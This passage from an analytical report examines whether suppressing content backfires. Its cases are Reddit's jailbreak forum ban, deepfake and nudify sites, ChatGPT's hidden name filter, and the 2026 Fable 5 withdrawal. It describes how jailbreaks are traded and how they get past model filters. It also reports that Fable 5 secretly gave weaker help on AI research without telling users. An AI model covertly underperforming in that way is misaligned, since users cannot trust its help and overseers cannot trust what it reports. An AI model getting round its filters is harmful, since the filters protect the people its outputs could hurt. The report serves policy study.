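Later reports show that jailbreaking continued. Stevens's company observed jailbreak activity throughout the year from July 2025 to July 2026, with the ban roughly in the middle, but that doesn't show whether the ban increased or reduced jailbreaking. Open Measures describes people finding jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, developing them on Discord and selling them on Telegram. Reddit isn't on that list, but Open Measures focuses on fringe platforms and might have left it out even before the ban.

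In the 2023 data, r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied 225 of the 1,405 jailbreaks, or 16 percent. The six Discord servers together supplied 33 percent, and the website FlowGPT supplied 29 percent. If the shares were similar in 2025, most jailbreaks were already coming from elsewhere before Reddit's ban.

Only 183 accounts, about 1.4 percent of the forum's members, had posted those 225 prompts. The same proportion of 229,000 would be about 3,100 people. This estimate is rough because forums often gain readers faster than contributors, but it suggests that the great majority of members came to read and copy prompts. These readers probably responded to the ban differently from the people who wrote the prompts. Committed contributors are likely to know each other and hear about a new server, while someone who visited twice a year may find the page gone and give up.

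Reddit's earlier quarantines offer similar evidence, since they kept many newcomers away but barely changed what existing members did. People also need an invitation link to join a Discord server, which is a small barrier. So the ban probably reduced the number of casual users who could find a working jailbreak, but it probably did much less to stop the people who write them.

Closing the forum also has a drawback, because developers could read it too. A company can use a public list of jailbreaks, with comments about which ones still work, to patch them. The 142-day delay on Discord shows how long users can keep a prompt out of public view when they want to. If closing the forum halves the audience for each jailbreak but triples the time before a patch, total user-days rise by half.

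Developers can make up for some of that loss. Shen and colleagues found the Discord servers through a public directory, and a company's staff could do the same. A company that hosts a model also receives every prompt sent to it, including jailbreaks shared in secret, although it has to recognise those jailbreaks among millions of ordinary requests. Piet and colleagues built a second detector, for unfamiliar jailbreaks, which looks for prompts that have drawn harmful answers and checks whether they also get the model to answer other forbidden requests. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary prompts, it missed 4.1 percent of successful jailbreaks. On a service with 10 million ordinary prompts a day, however, that rate would produce 100,000 false alarms daily.

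### How to measure the effect of the ban

Outside researchers could repeat the 2023 survey to see whether prompts now take longer to get from Discord to public websites. That would show whether jailbreaking had become more hidden, but not whether it had become less common. Finding that out would require the records of a company that hosts a popular model.

The company could list the prompt families that first appeared on r/ChatGPTJailbreak in the six months before the ban and those that first appeared on sites that stayed open, then count how often people tried each group before and after December 2025. Attempts with both groups would tend to decline as people lost interest and patches took effect, so the difference between the two declines would be the estimate of the ban's effect. If weekly attempts with the forum's prompts fell from 10,000 to 6,000 while attempts with the others fell from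 10,000 to 7,000, the ban would account for 1,000 of the 4,000 fewer attempts with the forum's prompts.

Counting by prompt family rather than by site avoids overstating the ban's effect. Former members who moved to an open site would increase its traffic, which would make the ban look more effective in a comparison between sites. The company should also separate people who used jailbreaks before the ban from those who started afterwards. If the ban worked as friction, attempts by newcomers should fall most. An increase among newcomers would be a sign of a Streisand effect, since they may have learned about jailbreaks from news of the ban.

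New prompts matter more in the long run, and the lists of old ones would provide no information about them. The company could measure how long it takes to patch a new jailbreak after it first appears in the company's records, and how many people use it successfully in that time. A ban that reduced attempts but lengthened this period could still have increased harm, particularly if the remaining users were the more dangerous ones.

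The main weakness would be that companies release new models and filters every few months, and a release in the same weeks as the ban could change the results more than the ban did. GitHub's removals might offer better evidence, because takedowns on different dates are unlikely to all coincide with changes to the model.

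## Removing AI-made sexual images and the tools that make them

In 2018, long before it banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, Reddit shut r/deepfakes, a forum where people shared pornographic videos with real people's faces swapped in by AI. A website for such videos, MrDeepfakes, opened a week later, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). By November 2023 the site hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, nearly all of them female celebrities, and the videos had more than 1.5 billion views, according to research quoted in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

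The ban may not have caused that growth. Deepfakes became much cheaper and easier to make over those five years, and r/deepfakes might have grown even faster if it had stayed on a site as popular as Reddit. The ban clearly changed where people went for the videos, but its effect on how many they made or watched is unknown, because Reddit didn't leave a similar forum open for comparison.

After a well-known tool closes, its name can keep bringing customers to its imitators. DeepNude was an early program that turned photographs into fake nudes, only of women. A 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches online harm, found that searches for "deepnude" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to a tool of this kind within the first 20 results, according to 404 Media. ISD also found what looked like automated adverts that used the names of defunct tools to attract people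 still searching for them.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025. Its operators said in a notice that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that the site had lost data. A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Nobody has confirmed that the vote prompted the provider to withdraw.

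Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured what happened next on three forums that stayed open: 4chan and two they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. For each forum, they weighted the sections devoted to other kinds of pornography so that their combined weekly activity matched the deepfake section's as closely as possible before the vote. They treated any later gap between the two as the effect of the vote and the closure.

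They checked each result by repeating the calculation for the other sections, as if the law had targeted those instead. The table gives the average weekly gap over the 23 weeks after the vote.

| Section | What they counted | Weekly gap | Clearest departure of all sections tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | Yes |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | Yes |
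| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | No |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | Yes, but of only ten |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86 percent were requests for AI-made sexual images of real people. The posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

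In a later article, *It's Too Soon To Tell* (2026), Cuevas offers two explanations for the increases. Publicity about the law may have attracted new people to deepfakes, which would be a Streisand effect, or people may have moved from MrDeepfakes and from a model-sharing site that had tightened its rules.

Migration from MrDeepfakes probably doesn't account for all of Website A's extra contributors. The gap of 111 contributors a week adds up to about 2,560 over 23 weeks, while an earlier study counted only 1,880 people who had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. The comparison is rough, since MrDeepfakes may have gained contributors after that study, and some people who only watched videos there may have started posting elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also counted anyone who posted again after two months of silence as newly active, so some of the 2,560 were probably returning members.

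A third explanation is that AI image tools were improving quickly throughout 2025. The comparison sections mostly contained conventional pornography, so they would not have shared in a boom in AI-made material. A gap could have opened even if Congress had done nothing and MrDeepfakes had stayed online.

The timing gives some support to this explanation. Website A's deepfake section started to pull ahead in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the law or reacting to new British rules that came into force that month. On Website B, AI-generated posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply. Neither pattern looks like users arriving from a site that closed in early May. The increase on 4chan fits that date better, but 4chan had been offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes its recovery harder to interpret.

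The study is therefore good evidence that the vote and the closure did not suppress deepfakes on other sites, but much weaker evidence that they caused the increase. It also provides little evidence about the audience, because it counts people who post, not people who watch. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told CBS News that the closure made the videos less accessible and scattered the community, and that he didn't expect the community's next site to be as big or as prominent. Website A's deepfake section already had over six times as many contributors as the earlier study had found on MrDeepfakes, so he seems to have underestimated the alternatives. But people need an account to see that section. If that discouraged even a modest share of casual viewers, the number of people watching could have fallen while the number posting rose.

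### The limits on Grok

Grok's image editing got publicity before anyone had suppressed anything. X users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask the chatbot to change her clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same conversation. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days after Musk's post, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

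Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt that Musk's joke brought the feature a lot of extra attention. News coverage probably added to it. This attention was ordinary publicity for a tool that works. It could not have been a reaction to a ban, because X first restricted the feature on 8 January, when it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced that it had also blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

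In a sample from late December, about half of the pictures that Grok's account generated on X showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10 percent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

Requests for Grok to change a woman's appearance also fell. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted over 428,000 posts with such requests between November and the end of March. Most came between late December and 11 January. About 33,000 came in February and 15,000 in March.

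The drop in requests doesn't prove that the limits worked. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had predicted during the episode that requests would probably peter out as the trend passed. But people still made tens of thousands of requests in February and March, and ISD found that Grok seemed to have stopped fulfilling them. Conger and colleagues found Grok somewhat less strict in January, when it ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Whether or not the limits reduced requests, they prevented many images from appearing under women's own posts.

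Reactance theory might have predicted more defiance, because X suddenly took away something people had been doing the week before. There is no sign of that in the public requests, but some users may have gone elsewhere. Conger and colleagues noted that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that the app and website produced far more explicit material than Grok's account on X, including full nudity.

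Grok's overall share of the US chatbot market rose during the scandal, from 14 percent in December to 17.8 percent in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Grok was already growing fast, from 1.9 percent a year earlier, and the figures don't show how many of the new users wanted to make sexualized images of people.

The limits reduced the supply of new public images, but in late March ISD could still find sexualised pictures on X that Grok had made in December. Nobody outside the company can count the private images.

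### Withdrawing payment, hosting and advertising

Most nudify services, which undress people in photographs, have no parent company with a reputation to protect. ISD found 181 such websites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Earlier counts were 24 million for 34 providers in 2023 and, by ISD, almost 21 million for 31 sites in May 2025. These totals can't show how fast the market grew, because each covers a different list of sites.

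ISD also used a broad definition that included face-swapping and general image-editing tools without adequate safeguards, so many of the visits it counted may have had nothing to do with nudity. Its ten busiest sites received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator (2025) counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025.

Indicator's ten sites had 4 percent more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier. In between, MrDeepfakes closed, and Meta promised in June to crack down on nudify adverts. Traffic should have risen much more if that publicity had produced a large Streisand effect, and fallen if the pressure had worked. But the pressure was rather light, since Indicator found more than 25,000 nudify adverts on Meta's platforms during 2025.

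Restricting advertising would have little effect even if Meta enforced its rules perfectly. ISD broke down visits to the ten busiest sites it studied by traffic source.

| Source of visits | Share |
|---|---|
| Typing the address or using a bookmark | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links from other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display adverts | 2.7% |

Removing every display advert would cut visits to the sites by less than 3 percent, assuming nobody who had clicked on one found another route. Removing the sites from search results could prevent up to a quarter of visits. Both figures probably understate the long-run effect, because people who type in an address today may have first learned it from an advert or a search.

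Apple's and Google's app stores had taken a similar step by June 2026. ISD found that they no longer returned nudify apps for search terms that had worked in March. ISD doesn't report what happened to downloads.

Payment companies have more leverage in theory, because these services exist to make money. Indicator estimated in July 2025 that the business might be worth up to $36 million a year. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes how 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies in 2025 to cut the sellers off. ISD found that many sites had already prepared for being cut off. Some displayed a familiar card checkout but passed the money through cryptocurrency firms, while others took an in-app currency that customers could buy from an app store. One site recruited people to receive payments through their personal accounts and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

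These workarounds cost the operators money and make paying more awkward for customers, but they don't seem to cripple the business. One site claims to have paid over $2.6 million in commission to people who brought it customers, at up to 40 percent of what those customers spent. If the claim is true, the customers spent at least $6.5 million. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also review research on other kinds of problematic content, where sellers who lost mainstream payments or advertising usually found replacements. A better test for nudify services would compare how a site's income changed after a payment company dropped it with how income changed at similar sites that kept their payment services.

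MrDeepfakes closed for good because it lost a hosting provider, which makes hosting look like a more promising target. Two mainstream companies deliver the pages of roughly three-quarters of ISD's 181 sites, so either could disrupt many of them at once by withdrawing its service. However, MrDeepfakes was an archive built up over seven years, and its operators blamed lost data for their decision not to continue. A nudify service makes each image on request, so it has much less data to lose. Its operator can set up the same software at a new address, and ISD found that many operators already run several sites, apparently in part to protect themselves against takedowns.

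Lawsuits can reach operators who would otherwise move elsewhere. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024, and the number of services targeted had reached 22 by February 2026, according to Mantzarlis in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026). Some services shut down under this and other pressure, but Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites and judged that the business as a whole had adapted.

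None of these measures affects people who run open-weight image models on their own computers. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study of 4chan, found a group of 61 active providers who made images for others, encouraged more requests and taught newcomers to make images too. They wanted recognition as well as money. Because the group is small, prosecuting a few dozen people might reduce supply on 4chan more than any payment ban could, unless the newcomers they taught replaced them.

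### What the law requires

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers published images, not the tools that make them. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, according to *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* in the National Law Review.

A victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it is non-consensual. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. A platform that fails to do this can be fined up to $53,088 per violation. The law covers websites and apps that mainly host material from their users.

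The 48 hours start when removal is requested, and a victim may not discover an image for weeks. By the half-life formula, even removal two days after posting comes too late to prevent most of the exposure on a platform like Instagram. Removal does more good in an archive that people can search by name, where they may keep viewing an old picture for years.

The Act's definition of an intimate image also leaves gaps. The National Law Review points out that an ordinary swimsuit photograph probably wouldn't qualify. Many of the pictures Grok posted in January showed women in bikinis, so the Act might not require platforms to remove them.

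Early evidence on compliance is limited. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the platforms' duties, sent warning letters to a dozen websites as enforcement began. Cuevas found that 4chan had added instructions for requesting removal, but Websites A and B had not by mid-May 2026. He had not seen substantial deletions on 4chan and took this as a sign that few victims had sent requests. The first criminal conviction involving the Act came in April 2026.

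Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also banned selling, deploying or using AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or, for a company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban also covers services that don't adequately protect against such misuse, so a general-purpose chatbot can violate it even if it isn't marketed as a nudify tool.

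On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator. The count is too early to show whether the ban will work, but researchers can use it as a baseline. The European Commission asked Meta, Google and Apple what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Keeping them off might matter more than pursuing each site, because many visitors arrive through search.

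The EU's ban on nudify apps will be harder to enforce against open-weight tools. A shared model may have no operator in Europe to fine, and people who have already downloaded it can keep it. AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on a large model-sharing site, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request, The Next Web reported in *The EU is banning nudify apps*.

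Banning a tool can also provoke a legal fight that its maker is glad to publicise. In July 2026 xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick, who thinks such apps deserve public contempt, argued on Techdirt that the law was far too broad and let Musk pose as a defender of free speech. In terms of Martin's model, careless drafting gave an unpopular company a chance to look like the victim.

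### Why victims want images removed

For the person in the picture, the number of copies online matters less than who sees them. ISD found one person asking for a fake nude of a woman to leak into her group chat while she was in distress, and another asking for pictures of a teacher to get her fired. An image hurts a teacher far more on a site her pupils and their parents use than on an obscure forum none of them visit. Removing it from the site they use helps her even if a copy stays on the forum and the total number of copies is rising.

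Posts often include the victim's name or other identifying details, which can lead to harassment and stalking. When a platform takes down such a post, it removes those details along with the image, and they can be more dangerous than another anonymous copy of the picture.

Some victims object to the image being public at all, regardless of how many people have seen it. "I didn't give you my permission," a woman wrote under a sexualised picture that Grok had made of her, and she demanded that it delete the picture immediately. The scale of the problem also explains why child-protection groups have campaigned so hard. A UNICEF study across 11 countries found that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025, according to Euronews (2026).

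Asking for removal is less likely to cause a Streisand effect than suing is. A request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act goes to the platform and need not be made public. Streisand's complaint drew attention because it was a lawsuit by a celebrity. Most people in these images are now private individuals, and few strangers would have reason to look for a picture of them.

To spare victims from reporting the same image repeatedly, a service called StopNCII creates a digital fingerprint of it, which participating platforms can use to remove copies and automatically block new uploads, according to El Español's *Los expertos alertan* (2026). In a letter, the FTC's chairman asked platforms to consider using this kind of technology, which the Act doesn't require. Fingerprints work well against reposts of an existing image, but they don't stop somebody from generating a new one from the same original photograph.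 For that reason, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued for banning the tools instead of relying on removal after the harm is done.

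## Cases of hidden names, deleted posts and a withdrawn model

Virkkunen wanted to stop harmful images before anyone could make them. OpenAI seems to have tried to prevent false statements about people in a similar way, by stopping ChatGPT from writing certain names. Users discovered the block in late November 2024.

### A name ChatGPT could not write

When anyone asked ChatGPT who David Mayer was, it began an answer, stopped partway, erased the text and showed an error message. The question first came up on Reddit on 26 November, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the error also appeared if the name was anywhere in a prompt, and it ended the chat. When users asked for the reason, ChatGPT replied that it had no restrictions on particular names apart from general privacy and copyright criteria.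 This behavior suggests that a separate filter was blocking the name, rather than the model refusing to answer.

People soon treated the block as a puzzle. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) describes users who tried ciphers and riddles, and one who changed their account name to David Mayer and asked ChatGPT to read it back, all without success. They probably took the block as a sign that the name mattered. Reactance is a poor explanation, because hardly any of them can have wanted to write about a David Mayer the week before, so they had lost nothing they valued. Reddit's conspiracy forum had five threads on the subject, and many people there guessed, without evidence, that the name belonged to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking fortune.

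The puzzle also exposed other blocked names. The AI Incident Database lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT had made false accusations against at least two of them. It named Hood, an Australian mayor, among the guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). It also accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist. Blocking their names would stop ChatGPT from repeating such claims, but OpenAI did not confirm that this was the purpose.

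OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the problem, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Several of the other names still triggered the error, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported. By calling one block a mistake and leaving the rest in place, OpenAI gave people reason to think the rest were deliberate. It would have revealed less by declining to discuss individual names, though the speculation about Mayer would probably have continued.

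The episode drew a lot of attention to the names but barely changed anyone's access to information. Search engines and ChatGPT's main rivals did not restrict Mayer's name, so people could still find information about him elsewhere. Readers who learned about Turley from the coverage heard the accusation together with his denial, while ChatGPT still couldn't present the accusation to anyone as fact. That is a bad result for someone who wants nobody to connect their name with the accusation, but it may be acceptable to someone who mainly fears that an employer will ask a chatbot about them and believe the answer.

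The list of blocked names had at least one potentially harmful use. According to the first of these database reports, an attacker could use a name that always breaks ChatGPT's output to interrupt some users' work. The block also made ChatGPT less useful to people who shared a blocked name.

Neither 404 Media nor Cuthbertson gives figures for searches or for attempts to get around the filter, so the size of the reaction is unknown. OpenAI could have counted how many prompts contained each name before and after the story broke. The names that stayed blocked would be the most informative, because people had less reason to be curious about Mayer once ChatGPT could write his name again.

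A user who posted *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* on OpenAI's forum called the result a Streisand effect and blamed the ambiguous error message. That explanation is a guess, but a plausible one. An answer that vanished halfway through looked like an attempt to hide something, while a reply that ChatGPT couldn't discuss a particular private individual would have looked like many other refusals.

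A hidden safeguard can also cause trouble. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5, a model that would give users less effective help with developing advanced language models and not tell them. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's technical document. On 11 June, two days after the release, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company had apologised after an outcry and promised to make the safeguard visible. The following night, Anthropic had to withdraw the whole model.

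### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations, which used it to defend their software. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked many requests about hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials on another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

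At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

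Officials gave several reasons for the order. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he added in the post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The CyberWire reported that the National Security Agency reviewed the claim and believed people could get past Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, the more dangerous version (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

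The jailbreak may not have been the only concern. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order but argued that they didn't need to.

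In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, known flaws, and it reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule requiring recalls over findings like this one would stop nearly all new releases.

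Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for reporting software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the supposed jailbreak was an ordinary defensive request that programmers need to make to secure their own code. The researchers had to do several steps by hand to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. She thought any attempt to block the request would make the model worse at defence.

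Moussouris is well qualified to judge, but she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic chose her. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. About a hundred security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but their support carries less weight because the signatories she knew of had not read the paper.

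Her description of the request is compatible with some of the government's concern. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses, as Kahn (2026) pointed out. The disagreement is about whether attackers would gain anything they couldn't easily get from another model.

### How the method became public

The government's order targeted the model, and its letter gave no details of the jailbreak. Anthropic itself described the method in general terms in its statement that evening. Three days later, Kahn's article put the exact words in a *Fortune* headline, and Willison repeated them on his blog for software developers. Moussouris joked about printing them on T-shirts, as campaigners did with encryption code in the 1990s to mock export controls.

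The order seems to have caused most of the attention to the method, even though the government wasn't trying to stop people from talking about it. Without the order, few people would probably have heard of the method, because Amazon had reported it to Anthropic privately and Anthropic could have fixed or dismissed it without telling the public.

Anthropic fought the order in public, as Martin's model would predict. Its best argument was that the jailbreak was trivial, which was hard to show without describing the jailbreak. A company accused of having a truly dangerous jailbreak would be in a more difficult position, since its best public defence might also help attackers.

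The fight itself was also news, and readers could follow it without any interest in hacking. The American government had never before stepped in to limit the release of a leading AI model, and Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Techdirt's Mike Masnick was using Fable 5 when it went offline. His article, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026), compares some investors' support for the order with their anger at milder rules under President Biden.

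### Whether the publicity made anything more dangerous

Publicity greatly increased the number of potential users of the method, but they had only about an hour to try it on Fable 5 before the model went offline. Willison had read Anthropic's statement by 9:01 pm on 12 June, and a script he was running lost access to the model at 9:59. The public had no access again until 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

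Even a filter that works 99 percent of the time can let many people through if enough of them try. If 10 people had used the method before the order and 100,000 each tried it once after the model returned, about 1,000 would succeed, a hundred times as many as before. But the true number before the order was probably much higher than 10. If the request was as ordinary as Moussouris claims, many programmers must have made it in Fable's first three days without knowing that anyone would call it a jailbreak.

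Whether the answers would help an attacker matters more. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. If these results are right, somebody who learned the method from the news gained almost nothing, because weaker models would do the same work. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. The signatories of the open letter agreed that other models could do similar work, but they relied on general experience rather than Amazon's evidence.

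The publicity might also have led people to try variations. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives the filter's success rate against the technique in Amazon's paper, but not against altered versions. The 2023 tests by Shen and colleagues showed that small alterations can make a large difference. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. This is mildly reassuring, but hardly anyone outside the company had been able to look for one during the previous 18 days.

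The patch itself may have done more harm than the publicity. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag more harmless requests during routine programming. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this slows down the people who fix software, while attackers carry on with other models. She offers no data on how much slower the defenders became or what the attackers did. If she is right, the order increased the danger by weakening a defensive tool, and suppression would have done this harm even if nobody had heard of the jailbreak.

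People who lost Fable 5 could also switch to open-weight models, which no government can recall. *Investor and Informant*, a newsletter article, reports that two Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, announced such models within a day of the order, and that Zhipu's shares closed 33 percent higher the following Monday. The order may have helped the developers market their models, but models that large take more than a day to train, so work on them must have begun before the order. The rise in Zhipu's share price also doesn't measure how many Fable users switched.

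The suspension clearly did cut off the general public's access to Fable 5. Some Chinese companies train their own models on the answers of American ones. Lawfare argues that the controls would probably have stopped them from doing this with Fable, but only by stopping everyone else from using it too.

Anthropic was in a good position to measure the effect of the publicity. It keeps Fable users' data for 30 days, so when the model returned on 1 July, it should still have had the records from 9 to 12 June. It could have compared how many accounts made the request before the order and after the return, and checked whether the new accounts then did anything that looked like an attack. *Redeploying Fable 5* includes no such comparison.

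### Deleted posts that never make the news

The name filter and the Fable order became famous because something went wrong. If Mayer's name had never been on the list, the other five might have stayed blocked for years without news coverage. A collection of well-known backfires isn't enough to estimate the risk, because that also requires knowing how many times anyone tried suppression.

News coverage can make a rare outcome look normal. Suppose platforms delete 100,000 posts and 1 percent of the deletions backfire. If journalists cover one in 20 of the 1,000 backfires and one in 10,000 of the other 99,000 deletions, they will write 50 stories about backfires and about 10 about the rest. About five in six stories would then describe a backfire, although only 1 percent of the deletions backfired. These figures are invented, but some imbalance is almost certain because journalists have little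 reason to cover a deletion that nobody objects to.

Google receives an enormous number of requests to remove links from its search results, and very few become public controversies. In 2016, Xue and colleagues studied links that Google had removed and others had then republished. On average, republication did not lead to a spike in traffic, although it did in some cases. This is better evidence than a list of famous cases because it includes links that attracted no interest. It probably still overstates the usual risk, since most removed links are never republished.

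However, a removal that nobody notices isn't necessarily a success. A deleted post might have had no future readers anyway, or its readers may have found a copy elsewhere without complaining. Similarly, even if ChatGPT's block on Turley's name worked perfectly, another chatbot could still generate a similar accusation. Turley told 404 Media that he didn't know why the error was happening, so he couldn't judge whether the block helped him.

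A count based on newspaper stories would also miss backfires within a single community. A diving company in the Maldives sued the owners of a scuba forum over users' posts alleging that its equipment was unsafe. The case did not become national news, but it drew a lot of attention among divers and made the company's recent name change more widely known.

Deciding whether suppression is worthwhile requires knowing how large backfires are as well as how often they happen, because a few can be enormous. If an ordinary removal prevents 100 views and a backfire on the scale of Streisand's adds 420,000, one backfire cancels the benefit of 4,200 successful removals. A platform's removals would then do more harm than good if one in 1,000 backfired, but not if one in 10,000 did. Individual cases can't distinguish between those two rates, but they can show that a particular kind of backfire is possible,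 and sometimes how it happened, as when OpenAI's correction of one name drew attention to the others.

To estimate the rate properly, researchers would have to choose removals before knowing how they turned out. They could draw a random sample from Lumen, a public archive where Google and some other companies send copies of the removal requests they receive. They could then spend several months tracking traffic to each item and to similar items that nobody had asked to remove. They would also need to search specialist forums for smaller reactions. Lumen doesn't cover chatbot refusals or filters, so a similar study of those would need records that only the AI companies have.

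## Counter-speech, silence and safe partial answers

If removing harmful speech can backfire, one alternative is counter-speech, which means leaving the post up and replying with a correction, an argument or an appeal. This gives nobody a deleted post to rally around, and many people prefer it on free speech grounds. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued that the remedy for bad speech is good speech, and some social media executives have made similar claims. Buerger (2024) points out in *Counterspeech*, a review of the research, that neither Brandeis nor the executives gave any evidence for this.

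Researchers have since run several field experiments, but the main ones compare replying with doing nothing. These can show whether a reply helps, but not whether it helps more than removal would.

### Replies to people who post hate

*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) reports an experiment from August and September 2015 on 242 Twitter users who had aimed a racist slur at somebody and regularly used offensive language. Each user either appeared to be a white man or was too anonymous to tell. Munger sent most of them a short message, from accounts he controlled, reminding them that such language hurts real people. The accounts had either a white or a black cartoon face, and either about 500 followers or almost none.

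Only the replies from white accounts with many followers clearly worked. Over the first week, the men who got one cut their use of the slur by 0.26 times a day more than the control group did. The difference shrank to 0.11 over a month, and Munger could no longer detect it after two months. He estimates that the 50 men in this group together used the slur 186 fewer times in the month than they otherwise would have.

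One kind of reply seems to have backfired. Among the 84 users who showed a real name or face, those who heard from a black account with few followers used the slur more often afterwards. Munger suggests that some users were reacting against the pressure to change (reactance). But each of the five groups had only about 17 of these users, and he had predicted the opposite pattern, so the increase could easily be chance.

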